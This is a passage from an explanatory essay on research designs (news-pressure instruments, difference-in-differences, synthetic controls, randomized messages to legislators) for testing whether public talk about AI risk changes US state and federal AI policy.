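American presidents may similarly time executive orders to avoid attention. According to Balles and colleagues, Djourelova and Durante (2022) found that presidents were more likely to sign unpopular orders just before predictable big news. The pattern appeared only under divided government, when an opposing Congress was likely to create bad publicity.

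Timing of this kind could easily mislead a study of AI policy. A governor who has decided to veto a popular AI safety bill might do it on the eve of a major football final. If governors do this, a researcher who compares busy news days with quiet ones will find more vetoes on busy days and may conclude that inattention causes vetoes, when it only changed their dates. Conversely, a governor who wants credit for signing a bill will look for a quiet day. Companies can also choose when to disclose an incident or release a model.

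Unpredictable events are safer in this respect. An earlier version of *Attack When the World Is Not Watching?* reports that only predictable events affected the timing of Israeli attacks. But the unpredictable events that fill American news are often disasters and acts of violence, which also create work for legislators. Foreign disasters would occupy them less, but Balles and colleagues found that these have little or no effect on US news pressure. The best instrument would be an event that is unexpected, heavily covered and unrelated to politics. Eisensee and Strömberg's list of the biggest news days contains a few, including the death of Princess Diana in 1997 and the Simpson verdict, but far too few for a study.

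### Publishing on random dates

Researchers can avoid having to find a suitable event by controlling the coverage themselves. In *How the News Media Activate Public Expression and Influence National Agendas*, King, Schneer and White (2017) recruited 48 mostly small American news outlets. In each experiment, a few outlets published articles on the same approved subject, and the researchers randomly chose which of two similar weeks the articles would run in. The 11 policy areas covered included jobs, immigration and climate, but not AI.

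The articles added about 13,000 Twitter posts on the policy area, equal to 62.7 percent of an average day's volume. These posts were spread over several days, so discussion for the whole week rose by roughly 10 percent, which is still a large effect for a handful of small outlets. The effect was near zero by the sixth day.

King and colleagues measured public discussion, not how officials responded to it. Their experiment could be repeated with articles on AI risk, this time counting statements by members of Congress, but the effect might be hard to detect. Schiff's data from 2017 to 2019 contain about nine congressional tweets on AI a week, so a 10 percent increase would add roughly one. With 35 weeks of extra articles and 35 without, as in the original experiment, chance alone would typically produce a difference of about 0.7 tweets a week. At 100 posts a week, a 10 percent increase would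 be about four times the typical chance difference. A real test would be less powerful, because members of Congress tend to post about AI in bursts when something happens. Still, members now say far more about AI than they did in 2019, which makes the experiment more practical.

Random publication also lets researchers choose the framing. They could assign articles about chatbots and children to some weeks, and articles about job losses or human extinction to others. A celebrity death can't separate the effects of these framings because it crowds out all of them at once.

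More recent experiments suggest that news coverage is unlikely to change political attitudes or policy preferences quickly. In *Experimental Evidence on the (Limited) Influence of Reputable Media Outlets*, Anand, King and colleagues (2025) worked with Focus Online, a large German news site. More than 15,000 readers volunteered for four experiments without knowing the subject. They saw what looked like the site's normal front page, with a true news item for some and a false version of it for others. The researchers told them the truth afterwards. In the crime experiment, 68.5 percent of those who saw the true item knew that crime had fallen, compared with 35.2 percent of those who read that it had risen. The effects on political attitudes and policy preferences were close to zero for all four subjects (crime, unemployment, renewable energy and the pay gap between men and women).

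This experiment compared true news with false news, and each reader saw only one short item, so it doesn't show that months of AI coverage would leave opinions unchanged. But if officials respond to an AI story within days, they probably aren't responding to a change in which policies the public wants. They may have learned something new from the story, or come to believe that voters were paying attention.

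### Designing an AI version

An AI version of the disaster study would need a large set of AI harms, a record of competing news and a list of quick official responses. It might look like this:

| Part of the study | Eisensee and Strömberg | AI version |
|---|---|---|
| Unit | A natural disaster abroad | An AI harm in a record that doesn't depend on journalists |
| Instrument | The Olympics and minutes given to the top three stories | Large sporting events, celebrity deaths and trials |
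| Coverage | Evening television news, up to 40 days after the disaster | Television, newspapers and political newsletters in the first week |
| Outcome | Whether the US sent relief | Whether an official wrote to the company, opened an inquiry or replied to a complaint |
| Window | No fixed limit | 30 days |

Choosing which harms to study is difficult because the AI Incident Database, which seems the natural source, relies on published reports, and competing news can keep an incident out of it. The missing incidents would then be disproportionately minor ones from weeks with a lot of other news.

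For example, suppose 100 AI incidents happen in quiet news weeks and 100 in busy ones, and 20 in each group are serious. Officials respond to half of the serious incidents and a tenth of the minor ones, whether or not reporters cover them. The database records every serious incident, but only 40 minor ones from the quiet weeks and 20 from the busy weeks. Officials therefore responded to 14 of the 60 recorded incidents from quiet weeks (23 percent) and 12 of the 40 from busy weeks (30 percent). Busy news appears to make officials more responsive, even though coverage had no effect on them.

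Disaster researchers face less of this problem because governments and aid agencies count the dead whether or not American television covers the disaster. The closest AI equivalents are the crash reports that US regulators require for automated vehicles, lawsuits over harm from AI systems, and complaints to consumer protection agencies. A study limited to such records would miss many kinds of harm, including most of those that warnings about catastrophe describe. Talk about AI risk may also affect how many people sue or complain, though unrelated news, such as a football final, is unlikely to affect complaints filed before it.

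### When AI is the top story

News pressure works as an instrument for coverage of a flood because floods seldom lead the American news, whereas AI often does. In the second half of September 2026, the top stories included the Security Council briefing, OpenAI's pause in training and the White House accord. If a researcher measured news pressure in the usual way, it could be high because AI was filling the broadcast rather than because other stories had pushed AI out.

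Removing AI stories from the measure doesn't solve this. If AI takes up 10 minutes of a 22-minute news broadcast, all other stories share the remaining 12, so non-AI news looks light because AI coverage was heavy. The instrument then depends on the coverage it is supposed to shift. Eisensee and Strömberg had a mild form of this problem and found that excluding all days with disaster stories made little difference to their results. They could exclude those days because 85 percent of the disasters that made the news did so on only one day. In 2026, AI stories may appear every day, so the same check might leave no days to study.

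A better approach is to list competing events in advance and measure their size without using news coverage. A sporting event's size, for example, could be measured by its audience in an earlier year. Hugging Face disclosed the attack on its systems three days before the 2026 World Cup final. One such case shows nothing, but with hundreds of AI harms, a researcher could compare those that became public during such tournaments with those that did not.

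The time of year also matters. Eisensee and Strömberg found that news pressure was low in May and June and high in September and November. Many state legislatures finish their sessions in late spring, and California's governor signs most bills in September and October. Unless researchers control for the month, they could mistake an effect of the legislative calendar for an effect of the news.

Even with a good instrument, the result would apply only to AI stories that are borderline newsworthy. An airline chatbot that misquotes a refund policy might make the news in a dull week but not in a busy one. The pause letter and the Hugging Face attack, which are the subject of most claims about AI risk talk, would have made the news in almost any week, so this method can't measure their effects.

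A study of marginal stories may also combine very serious harms with trivial ones. Eisensee and Strömberg estimate that a food shortage had to kill nearly 39,000 times as many people as a volcano to have the same chance of coverage. If journalists treat AI the same way, a hiring program that quietly rejects thousands of qualified applicants may be no more newsworthy than one strange conversation with a chatbot.

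### Busy officials and other channels

To test whether competing news distracts officials, a researcher can count acts that reporters almost never cover, such as routine notices from the same agencies. If those also become rarer during a tournament, the officials are probably watching it, and the exclusion restriction fails. The evidence from Congress is mixed. Kaplan and colleagues found no sharp change in the number of final votes on bills when a disaster struck, and members did not speak more about disasters immediately afterwards. But the House held fewer procedural votes, which may mean that members were partly distracted. A scheduled final vote also needs little preparation, while a letter to an AI company takes staff time, so the test should use routine acts that take about as much effort as the AI-related ones.

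A second difficulty is that much talk about AI never appears on television. In 2002, 82 percent of Americans named television as their main source of national and international news, according to a survey that Eisensee and Strömberg cite. An aide who works on AI policy today may get her news from newsletters, podcasts and social media, few of which have a fixed length. A newsletter that covers only AI will report an AI incident even on the day of a World Cup final. If officials rely on such sources, competing news will hardly affect what they know, and the study will have little to measure.

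Competing news may also reduce several kinds of coverage at once. Balles and colleagues found that their shocks crowded out national politics in both local television and local newspapers. When this happens, the estimate reflects the combined effect of all the lost coverage. A researcher who measured only television would attribute the whole effect to television.

Measuring television coverage has also become harder. Kaplan and colleagues found that in 2014 the archive Eisensee and Strömberg used stopped producing human-written summaries of weekday news on CBS, NBC and Fox News. A study of AI coverage since 2023 would have to classify transcripts or recordings with the same method throughout, because a change of method could look like a change in coverage.

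### How many AI events would it take?

With 5,212 disasters, Eisensee and Strömberg still had a standard error of 25 points. Setting aside the problem of how incidents get into the AI Incident Database, a study of the 750 or so that it held in 2024, with an equally strong instrument, would have a standard error of about

25 × √(5,212 ÷ 750) = 66 points.

Even a true effect of 68 points would be hard to tell from chance.

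The instrument would also be too weak. Economists judge its strength with an F-statistic, which measures how clearly the instrument predicts coverage, and usually want a value of at least 10. Eisensee and Strömberg's was about 11, but with 750 events it would fall to about 2. With an instrument that weak, the estimate tends to move towards the result of the ordinary regression that the method was meant to replace.

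Local news could provide more variation, because a local event, such as a city's team reaching a final, may crowd out a national AI story in one city but not in another. Researchers could compare how much coverage the same AI story got in many cities, then look at what state officials there did. Comparing coverage of a single story holds its seriousness constant, which removes one of the main confounders. But the final may also distract officials directly, and those who follow national news would hear of the story anyway.

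### Which official acts could respond in time?

Competing news changes coverage for days or weeks, while a law often takes many months. Over six months, busy and quiet news weeks mostly cancel out. If the amount of competing news each week were independent of the week before, its average over 26 weeks would vary only about a fifth as much as the amount in a single week. Almost every bill would therefore face similar competition from other news, leaving little difference between bills to compare.

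A busy news week may also delay talk about AI risk without reducing it. An investigation into biased hiring software can run two weeks later and attract just as much interest. Most reports on a natural disaster, by contrast, appear within days, and a storm that isn't covered by then usually stays out of the news. Using unrelated news to isolate the effect of attention therefore works best for stories that go stale, while randomizing publication dates is better suited to stories that can be delayed.

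Agency responses are probably the most suitable outcome to measure. A regulator's decision on whether to open an inquiry into a crash is similar to the ambassador's decision on whether to declare a disaster, since a few people can make it quickly and it leaves a dated record. Letters from state attorneys general to AI companies would also work, because there are 50 attorneys general and they can write without waiting for a legislature.

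Statements by legislators come even faster and are much more numerous, but they take little effort, and a senator's speech about an AI incident is itself AI risk talk. An effect on statements would show that coverage can put an incident on the agenda, but not that it changed a policy.

Hearings fall in between. Congressional committees normally have to give a week's notice and need time to find witnesses, so a 30-day window would miss many hearings that a story had prompted. A 90-day window would catch more of them but would also include many with other causes. Researchers could instead use the date a committee announced the hearing or first invited a witness.

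The method used for the House suits final votes on AI bills better than the one used for disasters, but there are few such votes. About 9 percent of the votes that Balles and colleagues studied fell on the most distracting days. At that rate, if Congress held 40 recorded votes on AI, only about four would fall on such days. State legislatures vote on AI far more often, and a researcher could compare their votes after a distant disaster with those on ordinary days. Somebody would first have to collect the positions of donors and voters on hundreds of state bills.

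## Can comparing states or countries show what would have happened without the talk?

Unlike studies of unrelated news, comparisons between places can cover the months or years it may take to pass a law. If campaigners warn loudly about AI in one state and hardly at all in another, the second state might show what the first would have done without the warnings. The two states will also differ in other ways, so researchers usually compare how much each changed instead of where each ended up, a method called difference-in-differences.

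### A comparison with four numbers

Suppose campaigners ran advertisements about AI risk in ten states in 2025 and nowhere else. The table gives the average number of AI bills per state.

| | 2024 | 2025 | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| States with the campaign | 10 | 25 | +15 |
| Other states | 4 | 10 | +6 |

The estimated effect of the campaign is 15 − 6 = 9 bills per state. The campaign states already had more bills in 2024, perhaps because their legislatures have more staff. But anything that adds the same number of bills in both years doesn't affect this estimate.

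The calculation assumes that the campaign states would also have gained 6 bills without the advertisements. Economists call this the parallel trends assumption. Callaway and Sant'Anna (2018), in *Difference-in-Differences with Multiple Time Periods*, describe it as "fundamentally untestable" because it is a claim about a counterfactual.

Researchers also have to decide whether "parallel" means that bills would have grown by the same number in both groups or by the same proportion. If they would have grown by the same number, the estimated effect of the campaign is 9 bills. But the number of bills multiplied by 2.5 in both groups, so if bills tend to grow in proportion to their starting number, the campaign states would have reached 25 anyway and the campaign had no effect.

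Data from earlier years can help settle this. If the 2023 averages were 4 and 1.6, both groups were already multiplying by 2.5 a year, which favours the second reading. Callaway and Sant'Anna formalised this check and tried it on data about minimum wages and teenage employment from 2001 to 2007. A simple comparison suggested that higher minimum wages reduced employment, but the groups of states failed the check. Allowing for differences among places made the estimated effect slightly smaller, and there was still evidence against parallel trends. A study of AI bills would have fewer years to check. Even if it passed, its estimate could be wrong, because campaigners may start advertising just when a bill's prospects improve.

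### Why some states legislate more than others

Fixed differences between states cancel out, but the traits that lead states to write AI bills may also make their bill counts grow faster.

In *Investigating the politics and content of US State artificial intelligence legislation*, Parinandi, Crosson and colleagues studied 181 state AI bills from 2018 to 2022, of which 27 became law. Each extra percentage point of unemployment was associated with about 65 percent lower odds that a state would adopt its first AI law that year. They suggest that legislators feared looking indifferent to jobs. The pandemic could also explain the pattern, since unemployment jumped in spring 2020, when many legislatures suspended their sessions. Higher inflation was also associated with fewer laws, but the study used the national rate, which is the same for every state in a given year. This makes the effect of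 inflation hard to separate from that of anything else that changed nationally, including talk about AI.

States under full Democratic control were somewhat more likely to adopt AI laws, though the evidence for this was weaker. Votes on AI also became more partisan between 2019 and 2022. If that continued, AI policy in Democratic and Republican states would have diverged even if they had heard the same warnings.

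More recent studies find similar divisions. In *Why AI policy thrives in some states and fades in others*, Denford, Dawson and colleagues (2026) found two combinations of traits that went with many AI bills. One was a Democratic lean and a younger population, and the other was high income and a Democratic governor. In *The Politics of AI Innovation in the US States*, Langehennig (2025) found that legislatures with more staff, longer sessions and better pay tended to have more AI bills. Virginia was one exception, ranking 33rd of 43 states on these resources but fifth in bills.

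The state traits associated with introducing many AI bills aren't always associated with passing many. A follow-up by Denford, Dawson and colleagues (2026), *Analyzing the passage of state-level AI bills*, found that AI bills failed more often in richer and better-educated states. Kim's doctoral dissertation on more than 600 bills, *Artificial Intelligence Policy under Uncertainty*, also linked larger economies and higher education to lower chances of passage. Bills were more likely to pass if they had more co-sponsors, or if the sponsor was politically aligned with both the legislature and the governor. If talk about AI grew fastest in rich states, a researcher might conclude that the talk produced bills and prevented laws, when the states' wealth explained both.

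Legislative calendars can also distort the comparison. Texas, Montana, Nevada and North Dakota hold regular sessions only in odd-numbered years, so their bill counts drop sharply in 2024 and rise sharply in 2025 regardless of how much people talk about AI.

Elections can change the party in power in several states at once. *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (Lau, Frame and colleagues, 2026) reports that Democrats won six more governorships and took full control of six more state governments in that month's elections. A study that runs into 2027 would have to allow for this, but controlling for the party in power might be a mistake. In an NBC exit poll, more than half of voters said that AI and data centres weighed heavily on their choice. If talk about AI helped Democrats win, the change of party is part of how the talk affected policy, and controlling for it would remove that part of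 the effect.

### When campaigns start in different years

Campaigns rarely begin everywhere at once. Researchers usually handle this with a regression that gives each state and each year its own constant and estimates a single effect for all the campaigns. That estimate can be badly wrong if the effects grow over time.

Suppose two states would each have 5 AI bills a year without a campaign. A campaign adds 2 bills in its first year and 6 in its second. One state's campaign starts in 2024 and the other's in 2025:

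| | 2023 | 2024 | 2025 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Early campaign | 5 | 7 | 11 |
| Late campaign | 5 | 5 | 7 |

Between 2023 and 2024 the early state gained 2 bills and the late state gained none, so the comparison correctly gives 2. Between 2024 and 2025 the late state gained 2 bills, but the early state gained 4 because its campaign was still building up. Using the early state as the comparison therefore gives 2 − 4 = −2. The regression averages the two estimates, which gives an effect of zero even though both campaigns worked.

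Goodman-Bacon (2021) showed that the regression is always a weighted average of two-group comparisons like these, as *Difference-in-Differences for Policy Evaluation* (2022) explains. Some of the comparisons use places that have already had the exposure as controls. This doesn't bias the result if the effect stays constant once it begins, but *Two-Way Fixed Effects and Differences-in-Differences with Heterogeneous Treatment Effects* (2021) says that assumption is often implausible. Free software can calculate how much weight the regression gives these comparisons.

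Callaway and Sant'Anna avoid them by estimating a separate effect for each starting year and each later year. For states whose campaign started in year g, the effect in year t is

(their average change from year g − 1 to year t) − (the same change in states without a campaign).

The comparison states can be ones that never have a campaign or ones whose campaign hasn't started. In the example, the late state can be the comparison for 2024, but no comparison state is left for 2025. If a third state had no campaign and stayed at 5 bills, the method would correctly give 6 for the early state and 2 for the late one in 2025.

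The method also assumes that a state, once exposed, stays exposed. That assumption fits minimum wage laws better than it fits talk about AI, which can surge after an incident and fade within a month.

### Building a comparison state

Sometimes only one state has a campaign and no other state resembles it. A synthetic control is a weighted average of other states, built to match the exposed state before the campaign began. Here is an invented case in which the campaign starts in year 4:

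| AI bills | Year 1 | Year 2 | Year 3 | Year 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Campaign state | 6 | 9 | 12 | 20 |
| State A | 4 | 6 | 8 | 10 |
| State B | 10 | 15 | 20 | 25 |
| Two-thirds of A plus one-third of B | 6 | 9 | 12 | 15 |

The mixture in the last row matches the campaign state exactly for the first three years, although neither A nor B resembles it alone. The estimated effect is the gap in year 4, which is 20 − 15 = 5 bills. With real data, a computer searches for the weights that give the closest match. The weights can't be negative and must add up to 1. Researchers usually match on other traits too, such as income.

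The best-known example is *Synthetic Control Methods for Comparative Case Studies* (Abadie, Diamond and Hainmueller, 2010). In 1988 Californians voted to raise the tax on cigarettes and spend some of the money on anti-smoking campaigns. Abadie and his colleagues built a synthetic California mostly from Utah, Nevada, Montana and Colorado, with a little Connecticut. By 2000, annual cigarette sales in the real California were about 26 packs per person lower than in the synthetic one.

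To judge whether chance could produce such a gap, they ran a placebo test, which has three steps:

1. Pretend that each of the other states had the programme, and build a synthetic control for it.
2. Divide the size of each state's gap after the programme by the size of its gap before, because a state that never matched well will have a large gap anyway.
3. Rank the states by this ratio.

California ranked first of 39. If the programme had no effect and every state was equally likely to rank first, the chance of this would be 1 in 39, or 2.6 percent.

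With all 50 states, the smallest possible p-value is 1/50, or 0.02. A state that ranked third would have a p-value of 0.06 and miss the usual threshold of 0.05. Researchers have to drop comparison states that had campaigns of their own. If only 14 comparison states were left, the smallest possible p-value would be 1/15, or about 0.07, so even a very large effect could not be statistically significant.

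AI bills are difficult to match as well. Pham, Radiya-Dixit and colleagues (2026), in *Using AI to Make Sense of AI Policy*, counted 176 in New York from January 2023 to mid-April 2025, ahead of Massachusetts with 119 and California with 112. A weighted average of other states can't exceed the highest of them, so it couldn't match New York's total. A match would also be more convincing if it held over a long period before the campaign, but the 181 bills in Parinandi's data average only 0.7 per state per year, so many states would match each other simply because they had almost no AI bills.

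### Which bills count?

All these methods need a count of AI bills, and the published counts for 2025 differ twentyfold. Some come from bill trackers' own reports, such as the Future of Privacy Forum's *The State of State AI* (2025). Others appear in commentaries, including Winters and Weiland's *Debunking The Deregulators* (2025), Hayden's *Patchwork or Consensus?* (2026), and Botero and Zweifel-Keegan's *Five AI trends in the 2026 US state legislative session*.

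| Tracker | What it covers | Bills | Laws |
|---|---|---|---|
| MultiState | AI-related bills | 1,136 | 136 |
| Vanderbilt AI Law Lab | AI bills active in 2025, as of 11 August | 1,065 | 219 |
| National Conference of State Legislatures | Bills affecting the private sector | 589 | – |
| Future of Privacy Forum | Bills that could affect private AI development and use | 210 | – |
| International Association of Privacy Professionals | General rules for private organisations, as of July | 56 | 6 |

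The Vanderbilt tracker has fewer bills than MultiState but many more laws, so the two must use different definitions of what to include. Counting laws instead of bills can also change how states rank. In Vanderbilt's data, California and Illinois were among the five states with the most bills, but ranked 12th and 34th in laws. States that Trump won in 2024 had 42 percent of the bills and 62 percent of the laws.

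Mixing trackers would be worse. The National Conference counted 86 private-sector bills in 2023 and roughly seven times as many in 2025. A researcher who combined its 2023 count with Vanderbilt's 2025 count would report a twelvefold rise. Even a single tracker's figures need careful dating. Brookings' *How different states are approaching AI* listed 260 measures by late June 2025, while Denford and colleagues used 385 from Brookings' tracker in their January article. They describe the bills in one place as dating from January 2023 onwards and in another as coming from the 2025 session alone.

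Many AI bills also don't regulate anyone. About 30 percent of the bills Pham and colleagues found would set up task forces. Of the 276 laws from 2023 to 2025 that Hayden examined, only 33 placed specific duties on companies that develop AI or organisations that use it. Some of the others funded universities or wildfire forecasting.

Open States, a free database of bill texts, lets researchers apply their own definition of an AI bill. Pham and colleagues searched it for terms such as "facial recognition" and "large language model", then removed about 89 budget bills and any bills that mentioned the terms only in passing. Kim found that legislators often reintroduce the same text in a later session or file duplicates in one session. Researchers should therefore count distinct proposals as well as bills. They also need every dated version of a bill, whereas Pham and colleagues analysed only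 the latest.

As with lobbying filings, talk can inflate the count of AI bills if sponsors start adding the words "artificial intelligence" to bills on other subjects. Reading each bill and recording what it requires would reduce this error.

### No state is outside the national debate

Comparing states or countries is difficult mainly because people everywhere hear most AI risk talk. A legislator in Wyoming could read the pause letter as easily as one in California, so comparing states can't show what would have happened without it.

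In the first example, bills rose by 6 in the states without advertisements. National talk about AI might have caused all 6. Difference-in-differences subtracts this rise from both groups, which removes any effect of the national talk and leaves only the effect of the local campaign. If the campaign had added nothing, the estimate would be zero, however many bills the national talk had caused.

Comparing countries is also difficult, because journalists worldwide covered the extinction statement, and the countries that heard less of it differ from the United States in language, government and technology industry. The European Union's 27 members share one AI Act, so they can't count as 27 separate results. Researchers have three main replies to this objection, each relying on some remaining difference in exposure to the talk.

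### Places that hear more

Comparing places could help because some hear more about AI risk than others. A local campaign is the clearest case, but campaigners choose where to spend their money. They are likely to pick states with a sympathetic committee chair or a bill already close to passing, and those states might have acted anyway. A group could avoid this bias by listing equally promising states and choosing among them at random.

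Television markets create differences in news coverage that campaigners didn't choose. Viewers in northern New Jersey get New York stations, and those in the south get Philadelphia's. If New York stations covered AI much more heavily than Philadelphia's, a researcher could compare legislators from the two ends of the state, who share a governor and a legislative calendar. Snyder and Strömberg's *Press Coverage and Political Accountability* (2010) uses a similar approach, comparing congressional districts by how closely they matched newspapers' sales areas. Where the match was poor, newspapers wrote less about the local representative, who testified at fewer hearings and voted against the party less often.

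For AI, this design can test whether coverage affects which bills legislators sponsor or support, but not whether it leads New Jersey to pass a law, because the outcome is the same at both ends of the state. If legislators learned about AI from national newsletters, there would also be little difference in exposure to compare. And stations in New York City may cover AI more because many of their viewers work with it, so the audiences would differ as well as the coverage.

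Researchers could instead rank states by how much people there use AI or work in the industry. *Anthropic Economic Index report* (2025) measured use of the company's Claude models relative to working-age population and found it highest in the District of Columbia, Utah and California. But use was about 1.8 percent higher for each 1 percent increase in income per person, and richer states also introduce more AI bills, so income could explain a link between use and bills. *The emerging AI 'revolution tranquille' in America* (2025) provides another measure by analysing a federal survey of businesses by state, but use was still low in every region, which leaves less contrast to study. Neither source measures talk about AI risk, and someone who uses a chatbot every day may hear many warnings about AI risk or none.

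### Multiplying local exposure by national talk

A second reply combines a fixed local trait with changes in the national debate:

exposure of a state in a month = its share of AI jobs × national talk that month.

Suppose 8 percent of jobs in one state and 2 percent in another depend on AI, and national coverage rises from 100 to 300 articles a month. Exposure, the share of jobs multiplied by the number of articles, rises from 8 to 24 in the first state and from 2 to 6 in the second. If the first state gains 8 bills and the second gains 2, dividing the difference of 6 bills by the difference of 12 units in the rise in exposure gives an effect of 0.5 bills per unit. Every state has some exposure, but the design compares larger increases with smaller ones, so it doesn't need an untreated state.

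But this works only if no other national change affected states in proportion to their AI jobs. Suppose talk has no effect, but a powerful new model appears in the month when coverage rises. Legislators respond to the model with one bill for each percentage point of AI jobs, so the first state gets 8 bills and the second gets 2. The researcher would again get 0.5 and attribute it to talk. AI jobs are a poor choice of trait because they measure exposure to the technology as well as to the warnings.

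A trait less connected to AI, such as how many people read a national newspaper before 2023, would reduce this problem, but those readers would still learn about the new model from the same newspaper. Researchers could also replace national talk with the amount of competing news, which is unrelated to model releases, but that brings back the problem that distractions are short and laws take a long time to pass.

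States may also respond differently to the same amount of talk. *Difference-in-Differences with a Continuous Treatment* (2021) examines comparisons between places with different amounts of exposure. Even if policy in two states would have followed parallel trends without the talk, the state with more talk may not show how the other would respond to the same increase. Legislators in a state with many AI companies may understand a warning better, or may worry more about losing the industry. A comparison between states would mix these differences with the effect of additional talk.

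### Comparing bills within a state

A third reply is to compare two kinds of AI bill in the same state. Warnings about catastrophe should mainly affect frontier bills, which cover the most advanced models. If those bills increase faster than, for example, bills on health insurers' use of AI, the state's wealth or governor can't easily explain the difference, because the comparison removes the effect of anything that influences both kinds of bill equally.

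The two kinds are hard to separate. Botero and Zweifel-Keegan found frontier bills in Illinois, Nebraska, Tennessee and Utah that also required plans to protect children. Vermont's H.341 combined rules for advanced models with rules for automated decisions. In cases like these, talk about chatbots and children might explain why a frontier bill gained support.

Warnings about catastrophe may also affect bills on other uses of AI. Suppose the warnings make legislators more worried about AI in general, leading to 4 extra frontier bills and 3 extra bills on other uses. The comparison subtracts the change in other bills from the change in frontier bills, so it gives 1, although the warnings produced 7 bills. If legislators instead drop 3 other bills to make time for the 4 frontier bills, it gives 7, although the total rose by only 1.

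Other AI bills have trends of their own, too. California and New York passed laws on companion chatbots in 2025. In 2026, six states under full Democratic control and eight under full Republican control passed similar laws, according to Tech Policy Press' *Where state AI legislation stands half way into 2026* (2026). Compared with chatbot bills, frontier bills could seem to have stalled even if warnings about catastrophe had doubled their number.

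### When states copy each other

Comparisons also go wrong if a campaign in one state changes policy in another, which is called a spillover. Suppose a campaign produces 6 extra bills in one state and a neighbour copies 2 of them. The comparison gives an effect of 6 − 2 = 4, which is too low for the first state and leaves out the 2 extra bills in the second. If the neighbour instead drops 2 bills it had planned while it waits to see how the first state's law works, the estimate is 8, which is too high.

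There is direct evidence of coordination between states on frontier bills. Alex Bores, the RAISE Act's lead sponsor, founded a private Signal group with nine members from seven states, according to Axios' *The exclusive Democratic group chat shaping AI policy*. They share bill text and compare what lobbyists tell them. Bores said that he and his co-sponsor removed a weakened section on outside audits partly because members feared that other states' laws would go no further. Part of New York's bill therefore depended on expected debates in other states. All the members are Democrats, so the group may have less effect on Republican states, but those states are also less similar to New York.

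New York's governor later signed the RAISE Act on condition that legislators amend it to be nearly identical to California's law. A study that used New York as the comparison for California would find almost no difference between the final laws, even if warnings in California had caused both. The Los Angeles Times' *Trump tried to block states from regulating AI* (2026) reported that a Massachusetts bill reproduced the same text and an Illinois bill borrowed from both states' laws.

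Across AI bills in general, copying seems much rarer. Pham and colleagues compared 1,804 state and federal bills with three templates, one from a civil rights group, one reportedly from the software company Workday and one from a conservative network of legislators. At most 25 bills, or 1.4 percent, met their standard for high similarity, which was that at least ten of a template's sentences closely matched the bill's text. *Patterns of Textual Similarity in U.S. State AI Legislation*, a conference paper on more than 600 bills, also found that copying between states was rare and mostly involved definitions. These averages are weak evidence about frontier bills, where borrowing is easy to find. Software also misses borrowed ideas that legislators put in their own words.

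Similar text doesn't show who copied whom, either. Four bills from 2023 closely resembled the civil rights group's template, which came out only in December of that year. The group may have borrowed from the bills, or sponsors may have amended the bills after the template came out. Citations are better evidence, and *U.S. State Guidance on AI in K-12 Education* (2026) uses them to trace how states influenced each other's advice to schools. Bills rarely cite their sources, so researchers would need drafts or interviews to trace influence on them.

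Parinandi and colleagues found no clear sign that states followed neighbours that had adopted AI laws. But their estimate was too imprecise to rule out a large effect, and sharing a border is a poor measure of influence when legislators from California and Vermont are in the same Signal group. One remedy is to treat states with known links as a single unit. Combining the seven states in the Signal group would leave 43 others for comparison and a smallest possible p-value of 1/44, but the comparison could no longer show which of the seven responded to talk.

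Rules also cross national borders. The EU's AI Act covers foreign companies that sell AI in Europe. A company that has already written safety documents for European regulators can supply them elsewhere at little cost, so it has less reason to oppose a similar law in Canada or Brazil. If a researcher used those countries to estimate what Europe would have done without a debate about AI, Europe's law would already have affected the comparison. Direct imitation may be declining in the United States, where Botero and Zweifel-Keegan found that broad bills like the EU's had become even rarer by 2026.

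### Federal attempts to override state laws

The federal government can also affect many states at once, but not equally. On 11 December 2025 President Trump signed an order that threatened states with lawsuits and the loss of some broadband funding over AI laws his administration considered too burdensome. The Los Angeles Times reported that states still introduced more AI bills in 2026 than in 2025, but some Republican leaders cited the order when they blocked bills. If talk about AI also grew faster in Democratic states that year, a researcher could mistakenly credit the talk with a gap between Democratic and Republican states that the order had created.

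The White House sent a one-line memo opposing a Utah bill by Doug Fiefia, a Republican, according to NPR's *Trump wants a deadlocked Congress to move on AI* (2026). The bill never reached a vote. Keith (2026), in *Panelists Debate Federal Preemption as States Take Lead on AI Regulation*, reported that Fiefia had withdrawn it and planned to bring it back. A database would record a failed bill in 2026 and perhaps a new one in 2027, and a researcher who didn't know about the memo might look for a change in public concern to explain them.

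Federal pressure has also affected some kinds of state bill more than others. A draft law released in June 2026 would have put a three-year freeze on state rules about how companies build AI but let states regulate its use, according to Broadband Breakfast's *AI Preemption Battle Lands in Congress With Substantive Discussion Draft* (2026). A narrower bill, the FRONTIER Act, would block new state rules for AI developers on risk transparency, outside audits and incident reporting, but not protections for children. State legislators who expected either bill to pass had less reason to write frontier bills but could keep writing chatbot bills. The within-state comparison would then understate the effect of warnings about catastrophe.

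Ending a study before the December order would avoid some of this. But Congress had already debated a ten-year ban on state AI rules, which the Senate rejected by 99 votes to 1 in July 2025. The period when states faced little threat of federal preemption therefore runs only from 2023 to about the spring of 2025, and the first frontier AI laws came after it.

Future legislative sessions may be harder to compare. Broadband Breakfast's *Privacy Group EPIC Contends No President or Agency Can Erase State AI* (2026) reported that one of the FRONTIER Act's sponsors now wants it to override only state laws weaker than the federal one. States could still pass stricter laws, but would have little reason to pass one that merely matched the federal rules. The number of new state laws could then fall even if talk about AI risk was still changing what legislators wanted.

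## What happens when legislators and staff are randomly sent messages about AI?

Researchers can randomly choose which legislators receive an extra message about AI, even though all of them hear the national debate. If a think tank emails a warning to a random half of legislative offices, the two halves should on average have similar politics, face similar lobbying and see the same incidents in the news. Any difference in what the two halves do next, beyond what chance would produce, comes from the email.

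### Six emails to state legislators

Schiff and Schiff (2023), in *Narratives and Expert Information in Agenda-setting*, tested this in late 2021, a year before OpenAI released ChatGPT. Working with an AI think tank, they emailed the offices of all US state legislators, more than 7,300 in total. Every email invited the office to a webinar on AI that December, and the rest of what each office received was randomly assigned.

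Some offices got a story about either Robert Williams, a Michigan man whom Detroit police wrongly arrested after facial recognition software misidentified him, or growing competition between the United States and China. Other offices got neutral facts about AI and a link to a fact sheet. The control group got only background on the think tank and a link to its website. Each of these three types of email had an economic and an ethical framing, which made six versions.

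Schiff and Schiff counted an office as engaged if someone there clicked on the story or fact sheet, or signed up for or attended the webinar. Compared with the control emails, expert information raised engagement by 28 percent and stories by 34 percent. The economic and ethical framings worked equally well, regardless of party. In Schiff's study of tweets, by contrast, public discussion of AI ethics did not predict congressional attention.

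The experiment is good evidence that a short message about AI can get a legislator's office to look at more material. It doesn't show whether such messages change policy, because the researchers measured clicks and webinar attendance, not bills or votes. It also didn't test warnings of catastrophe. The story about Williams is talk about AI risk in the ordinary sense, but the one about China is partly an argument for developing AI faster.

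### How large is a 34 percent rise?

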